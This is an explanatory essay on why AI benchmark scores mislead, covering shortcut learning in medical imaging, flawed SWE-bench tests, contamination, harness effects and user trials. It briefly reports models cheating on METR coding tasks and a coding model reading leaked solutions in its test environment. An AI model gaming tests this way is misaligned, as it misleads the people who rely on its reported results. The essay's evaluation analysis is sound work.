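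Even when a model uses no shortcuts, good calibration doesn't guarantee that its confidence is useful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust, and the made-up model has the same defect.

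A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it is perfect. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, discrimination was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

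With the earlier payoffs, this sacrifice would be worthwhile. Acting on all 100 answers would give 75 − 100 = −25, while acting only on those the model doesn't withhold would give 36 − 20 = 16. But a company that wants a helpful model may not accept losing half of the right answers. Yona and colleagues point out that most of the leading models they compared on one factual benchmark rarely declined to answer and made many mistakes.

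Yona and colleagues propose that models should express uncertainty that reflects their internal state, so that a confident phrase means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This would help when a model's answers vary between attempts. It is less likely to reveal a shortcut, because a model that follows the same misleading cue each time may repeat the same wrong answer. Yona and colleagues accept that a model can be confident and wrong, and say that only better knowledge can fix those cases.

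### Rejecting a useful system

People can also trust a model too little. Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In research on a simulated factory line, an automated system's failures affected users' trust more than its successes did. The predictions in Vafa and colleagues' study also suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones.

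With the earlier payoffs, someone who refuses to use a model that really is 90% accurate gives up 0.5 per answer. Anyone who drops a model after its first mistake will usually reject such a model quickly, since it has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. An occasional mistake on a hard question is to be expected from a good model, but if a mistake shows the model relying on a misleading cue, the model may fail on a whole class of questions, and a user is right to stop relying on it for those.

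Aversion to algorithms is not universal. Yin and colleagues cite one study in which people distrusted a program that recommended jokes better than humans did. In another, people gave more weight to predictions about romantic matches and the popularity of songs when they thought an algorithm had made them. People were also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Some people may therefore mind the mistakes less than having no control over the result.

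An inflated score can contribute to undertrust as well as overtrust. In an exploratory analysis of how individual workers changed their behaviour after the feedback screen, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compared the model's accuracy with their own and followed it more if it had done better, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the main results, but it suggests that a user who expects 90% accuracy and sees 70% may reject a model that is still better than she is. If she gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a mistake, she would give up 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per answer on average.

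## What happens when high-scoring systems meet real users and real work?

Researchers have compared test scores with results in real use in medicine and software, two fields in which companies promote models by their scores. When a system does worse in use than its score suggested, the model may have relied on a shortcut and lack some of the skill it seemed to have. The test may also be faulty, for example because its scoring rule accepts bad answers. Or the model may have the skill and the test may measure it properly, but real use requires something the test leaves out, such as getting the facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter.

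These causes need different remedies. Better training might remove a shortcut, and a corrected test would give a more accurate score, but neither would help a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. A faulty test can also make a model look worse than it is.

### An X-ray system that recognised hospitals

An early study of medical images shows how a shortcut can look like diagnostic skill. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

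They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen image with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. They also set each network to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a hospital might for screening, and recorded its false alarms. These are the results for a network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai together:

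| New test images from | AUC | False alarms among images without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.931 | 29% |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 | 55% |
| NIH only | 0.733 | 77% |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 77% |

The network did much better on the pooled images than on either hospital's images alone. This can happen because a rule can score well on the pooled test without using the lungs at all, by rating every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every NIH image. In about 73% of the possible pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule ranks half of them correctly on average. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, which is close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

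A network can easily learn this rule from the images. When the researchers trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have helped much, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital.

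To test whether the pneumonia networks used such cues, Zech and colleagues made five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, a network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, the score on new images from those two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score was 0.641. The rise came from the link between hospital and disease, which is good evidence that the model used a shortcut. The Indiana scores are less certain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

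The pooled test also contributed to the problem by combining hospitals with very different patients. The Mount Sinai labels counted an image as pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where she works, so the network's ability to recognise her hospital doesn't help her diagnose a patient. The false alarm rate that matters to her is 55%, not 29%.

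Testing at a single hospital doesn't remove every cue of this kind. At Mount Sinai, another network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common (32.8% against 41.1% on the wards). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

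Some researchers found the same weakness in systems built to detect COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most of the published papers it reviewed took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could have scored well by telling children from adults. Scores may also fall when a system is tested on different patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of such patients, many of them treated later.

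### Exam questions without the right option

Language models now get nearly full marks on some medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores reflect reasoning. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions.

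All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 63 right answers to 57, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training, fell from 55 to 29, and the other three each got between 18 and 25 fewer right answers. Newer models have since replaced all six.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the new version is harder, because a doctor who could answer the original by recognising the best option now has to rule out every alternative. Models that work out an answer and look for it in the list also lose a way of checking their work, as they do in tests without options. The study had no human comparison, so it can't separate these effects from a shortcut, such as choosing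 whichever option usually goes with certain symptoms.

The differences between the models are more informative. If the changed questions were simply harder, every model should have lost points, but Llama lost more than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1, from a somewhat lower starting score. Llama's original score was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle cases where no listed diagnosis fits. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test had only 68 questions.

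### Diagnosis without the image

Some medical benchmarks combine a short case description with an X-ray, a photograph of the skin or another image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score on such benchmarks shows that a model can interpret images. They removed the images from questions taken from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

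| | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

These results alone don't prove that the models used shortcuts. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so a competent doctor would also do well on them without the images. The mistake is using these questions to measure image interpretation.

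Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would score 20% on average. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% without the images. The models must have found information in the wording or the options, or remembered questions from their training.

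The earlier formula for skill and heuristics gives a rough estimate of the inflation. If GPT-5 succeeds on 37.7% of the questions it can't solve from the image, then a score of 66.3% implies that it solves about 46% of them from the image (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.377 ≈ 0.66). Assuming that it only guessed on the rest would put that share at 58%. The calculation assumes that the model uses the same cues when it has an image, which the experiment doesn't establish.

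The answer options seem to have been an important source of cues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, exactly what guessing would give. With images, it rose to 90.9%, because unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out by looking at the image. The models may have memorized the original sets of options or learned patterns in how the question writers chose them. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images only from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and did not change o4-mini's score.

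GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the safe response when an assistant hasn't received the scan, and the one a doctor would want, but the scoring rule counted it as a mistake and rewarded models that guessed.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues changed the image in 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became right. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. They attribute the drops to learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. GPT-5 still chose the newly correct answer about half the time. A model that ignored the image would have kept choosing the old answer, so GPT-5 was making considerable use of the images.

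The experiments also show progress. With the images provided to both models, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than the older GPT-4o on the 175 questions that require them. Gu and colleagues call such gains real but modest. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

Newer models also have weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal, so a hospital couldn't use the score to work out which situations to worry about. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) varied how medical cases were presented to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. In 5 of 40 cases, contradictory material made GPT-5 abandon a correct judgement while the other three kept theirs. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's result on the study's main index by 39%. But when deciding which problem was more urgent, all four models changed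 only about 5% of their answers.

### Patients with a chatbot

A model can have the relevant medical knowledge and still fail to help the person using it. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, tested this with another team in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. Each person had to decide what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

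Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

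The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The controls, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one and were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing the right level of care, and about 43% of all responses were right.

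Performance dropped at two steps. First, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem, and the person later added more symptoms in only 7 of those. Second, people often failed to use a correct suggestion when they received one. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

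The main cause is therefore the difference between the test and real use. When tested alone, the model received a complete, well-written description, whereas users had to decide which details to mention and which advice to accept. But the models contributed to the failures too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

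The comparison between models and people also favours the models somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that named many conditions had an advantage over a person who named one or two. The results for level of care don't have this problem, and they show a smaller gap. The models alone averaged 56.3%, and the difference between Llama 3 alone and people using it was too small to be statistically reliable.

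Exam scores did not predict which combinations of model and scenario would go badly. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared the models' scores with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real users.

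The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three. Later models may ask better questions or explain their suggestions more clearly, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. The participants were also healthy people imagining common illnesses. Someone in pain might describe symptoms more fully because she feels them, or less clearly because she is frightened.

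### Coding tests that reject good answers

Companies also use benchmark scores to choose coding tools. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that such scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. One of the most widely quoted scores came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or requested feature, and must change the code to address it. The model gets credit if the changed code passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

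OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed faulty ones. The company stopped using it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

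Many of these faults could make a model score too low. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One test checked for a function named "get_annotation", which appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem was to fix a single mathematical bug, but the tests also covered two others.

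The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found hard. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. If a model could not solve any of those 82 without inside information, it could score at most about 84% without it. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which would leave only about 3 percentage points for genuine improvement.

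Contamination had the opposite effect. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, all three reproduced parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions for some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it.

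Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, but OpenAI didn't show that GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory. The audit does show how flawed tests and memorization can reinforce each other. If a test requires a detail the description leaves out, a programmer who read only the description will fail, but a model trained on the original solution may reproduce the detail and pass. The test then measures memory more than programming skill, especially among the last few unsolved problems.

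OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. Automated checks flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, working in groups of five, judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the unflagged problems as thoroughly, so the true number could be higher.

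Some faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, as they do in SWE-bench Verified, but others raise them. The engineers found that 9.4% of all the problems had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the problems are broken, solving every sound problem would give a model a score of only about 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, either because their tests were too weak or because it guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution.

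Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem, so nobody outside the company can check how much each fault contributed. The audits therefore don't establish whether the models' published scores are too high or too low overall, but they do show that a difference of a few points between two leading models is weak evidence that one is the better programmer.

### When the model cheats

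A coding test may also let a model cheat by getting its work accepted without doing the task. When METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, can handle, it got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

The estimate is lower if cheating counts as failure and higher if it counts as success, and the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A company that wants to know what the model will do if left alone has reason to count cheating as failure, since the company would not get the work it asked for. Someone studying the model's abilities might object that a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Cheating requires both a model that looks for a way around the task and a test that leaves one open.

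### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a complete and honest solution may not be good enough to use. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge into the official code. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written PRs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

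Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written changes as a baseline. Hypothetically, if they approved 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, the AI changes would have an approval rate of 50% relative to the human baseline. METR's estimate that roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests would be rejected adjusts for maintainers' strictness and inconsistency.

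daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, puts the maintainers' approval rate 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. It lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do what the description asked. A change that doesn't do its job but passes anyway reveals a fault in the test. Code that works but is hard to read or maintain is different, because the benchmark never claimed to measure that. There the problem is the gap between the test and the work.

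The study may also underestimate how useful the models are. A human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. The models date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and newer ones may write changes that maintainers accept more often. The study also found signs that maintainers' approval was improving more slowly than the automatic scores, but this evidence is weaker than the main result.

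### Do developers work faster with AI?

A maintainer who rejects a change has still spent time reviewing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 to measure the overall effect of AI tools on people's work. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them short enough to finish in an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

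The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Domenic, one of the participants, reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% longer. But the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

Using the tools on their own work did not correct these developers' inflated impression of them, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. In the speed-dating experiments, people saw on a screen how often the model had been right. Developers have no comparable record of a tool's effect, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, once with AI and once without.

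The trial measured a slowdown among people who already knew their projects well and were using the AI tools of early 2025. The same tools might have saved time for a beginner or a developer working on unfamiliar code. The trial did not test for shortcuts or examine a benchmark, so its results can't show that either caused the slowdown.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but could not get a reliable answer from it. METR (2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half nothing, for an average saving of 20%. If three quarters of those who benefit refuse to take part, the average among the remaining developers is 8%.

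METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than its 2025 trial suggested, according to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), but it considers its new data very weak evidence of how much faster. Others have still treated the data as a firm result. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% increase in productivity.

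*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis of the later data, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall. The estimate is 12% for tasks on which developers predicted a large benefit before they knew whether they could use AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most, though the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. All three figures come from the same incomplete sample. They suggest that developers may have some idea of which tasks AI will help with, even if they misjudge how much time it saves them overall.

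## What evidence would justify trusting a score?

People who quote a model's score usually mean that the model is better than a rival, that it has a certain skill, or that it will do a particular job well. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays could beat every rival in a fair comparison and still owe its lead to recognising which hospital each X-ray came from.

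| Claim | Evidence it needs | Mistake to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| It beats the other model | The same questions and test software for both, with error bars | Crediting the model for its settings or for luck |
| It has the skill | A partial-input baseline, altered items, fresh items and some grading of method | Mistaking cues, memory or guesses for skill |
| It will work here | A trial on local cases with the people who will use it | Assuming that the benchmark resembles the local work |

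### One model, two scores

A model takes a test through a harness, the software, prompts and tools that pass it the questions and return its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how few moves a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which built the test, ran Astra in two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

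| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in both effort setting and harness. With effort held constant, the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier moves. The standard one keeps only the notes Astra writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of this difference on the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded that model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once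 the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's models, and believes that a system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. A developer who will run Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the 99.9% score, while someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs results from a shared harness. But a shared harness may handicap a model trained to rely on features the harness lacks. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels.

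Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. When Astra also used the standard harness, its lead was about 55 points instead of 92, still a very large improvement.

Epoch AI found smaller effects on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Scores on simpler tests are less sensitive to the setup. With different prompts and randomness settings, one of OpenAI's open models averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. But the test has only 198 questions and its scores have a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences could be chance. Epoch AI notes that developers' own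 GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

An open model's score can vary widely depending on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced many of the losses to cut-off replies and refused requests, which it counted as wrong answers in this experiment. The low scores are a poor measure of GLM-4.6's knowledge, though customers of those hosts might have had the same problems.

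### When is a lead more than luck?

A model's score varies from run to run, even in the same harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a published gain of two or three points may be noise.

The configuration of the computers that run a test can add to the variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that it can move coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The makers of Terminal-Bench, another such benchmark, responded by running their tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits that did not affect the results.

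Repeated runs reduce these errors, but not the error that comes from having a limited set of questions. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. A company that claims its model is better in general needs an error bar for generalized accuracy.

If two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question, which is often more precise than comparing two percentages. Let b be the number of questions that only model A gets right, c the number that only model B gets right, and n the total. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

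√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 questions. If only A is right on 20 questions and only B is right on 5, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, and A's 3-point lead is unlikely to be luck. If those numbers are 65 and 50, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the lead could easily be luck. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each question to tell them apart.

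### Evidence of a skill

Each check for skill rules out a different explanation of a high score, so a buyer needs several. Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice law test, and evaluators then obtain these results:

- On fresh questions of equal difficulty, the model scores 78%, so memory of the old ones probably adds little.
- A version trained on the answer options alone scores 50%, where guessing would give 25%. The options contain cues, though the full model may not use them.
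- When experts change one fact in each question so that a different option becomes right, the model scores 65%. Lawyers lose only 3 points on the same changes, so harder questions probably don't explain most of the model's 15-point drop.

The model seems to have much of the skill, but the 80% score overstates it. The fresh questions alone could not have shown this, since they may contain the same cues. Secret tests protect only against contamination, so they may contain those cues too.

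When users can't verify a model's answers themselves, evaluators also need to grade how the model reached them. One way is to measure derivation-adjusted accuracy, which leaves out correct answers reached by a shortcut, but this measure is only as reliable as the judge that identifies the shortcuts.

Claims that a score is inflated need evidence too. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways answers can reach a model: through its training data, searches during the test, and the test software. Yang checked all three for nine configurations on a public leaderboard. None of the 27 checks ruled out a leak, and Yang confirmed actual incidents in four configurations. Yang says the results do not establish score inflation. A leak that was possible may not have occurred, and even a confirmed incident doesn't show how many points it added. Measuring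 inflation would take comparable tasks without the leak, so Yang drew control tasks from the same software projects, without looking at the models' results on them.

A score on new questions can also be misleading if the test software leaks the answers. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion weights, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently included later versions of the projects' code, and the model read the solutions there. New problems in the same environment would have had the same leak.

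### A trial on local cases

A model that does well on a benchmark may not do well even on similar work. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tested coding models on tasks based on Django, a toolkit for building websites, and found that the models often ranked differently than they did on standard benchmarks.

An organisation can test a model on its own cases. If it expects an accuracy of p and wants to estimate it to within a margin E at 95% confidence, it needs about

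n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

cases. For an accuracy near 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 984.

The formula assumes independent cases. A hospital that tests a model on five letters about each patient learns less than it would from the same number of letters about different patients, because letters about one patient tend to contain the same difficulties. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per patient and ρ is how strongly results for the same patient correlate. With five letters per patient and a ρ of 0.3, the hospital needs about 541 letters instead of 246.

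An average from such a trial can still hide a shortcut. Suppose a model that extracts drug doses from discharge letters picks the number closest to the drug's name. This works in most letters, but fails on "warfarin 5 mg reduced to 3 mg". If the model is right on 86% of ordinary letters and 26% of letters that record a change of dose, and a tenth of the letters record one, its average is

0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 26% = 80%.

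A model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of letter has the same average. Cues usually fail in a minority of cases, so those failures have little effect on the average, even when they are the most likely to harm a patient.

Among 246 random letters, only about 25 would record a change of dose. If the hospital counted these separately, it could see that the model does badly on them, but its estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, it would need 296 such letters, which would mean sorting through nearly 3,000 random ones. It could instead collect dose-change letters deliberately, test the model on them separately from the rest, and weight the two results by how common each kind of letter is. This works only if somebody suspects that dose changes matter, so staff should also read the model's wrong answers and look for patterns.

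Testing should also include the people who will use the system, since chatbots that named the right condition when tested alone often failed to help real patients. NIST's ARIA programme adds field tests with human users to its model tests, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. To learn whether a tool helps, a hospital could randomly assign letters to pharmacists working with or without it. This takes more letters, because the results from both groups are uncertain. If pharmacists get 80% right with the tool and 75% without it, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 534 letters in each group.

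Human judgments of a model's work also need a baseline. The Decoder reports that in METR's study of AI-written code, the maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, even though their projects had already accepted all of them.

Organisations that can't test several models themselves may be able to have NIST do it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme from July 2026 in which experts can supply their own data and tasks, and NIST tests leading models on them without giving developers access to the data. A hospital could get results on its kind of letter this way, but it would still have to find out how its pharmacists use the answers.

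### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Buyers can make few of these checks if companies publish only a percentage. Ganhotra proposes a norm for coding benchmarks: no leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score and contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions leave out
- steps taken to limit leaks, and the uncertainty that remains
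- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

A separate score on only the sound problems could be very informative. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems, or 80%. If 350 of the problems are sound and it solves 259 of those, it scores 74% on them. It must then have solved 141 of the 150 doubtful problems, or 94%. Perhaps the doubtful problems are easy, but a buyer would want to know whether the tests for those problems are too weak or the solutions have leaked.

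Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was checked, so nobody outside the company could verify the gain.

Even research papers often describe their tests poorly. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on agent benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models or fully specified the test environment. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in a single pass, and cautions that good disclosure doesn't make a result trustworthy.

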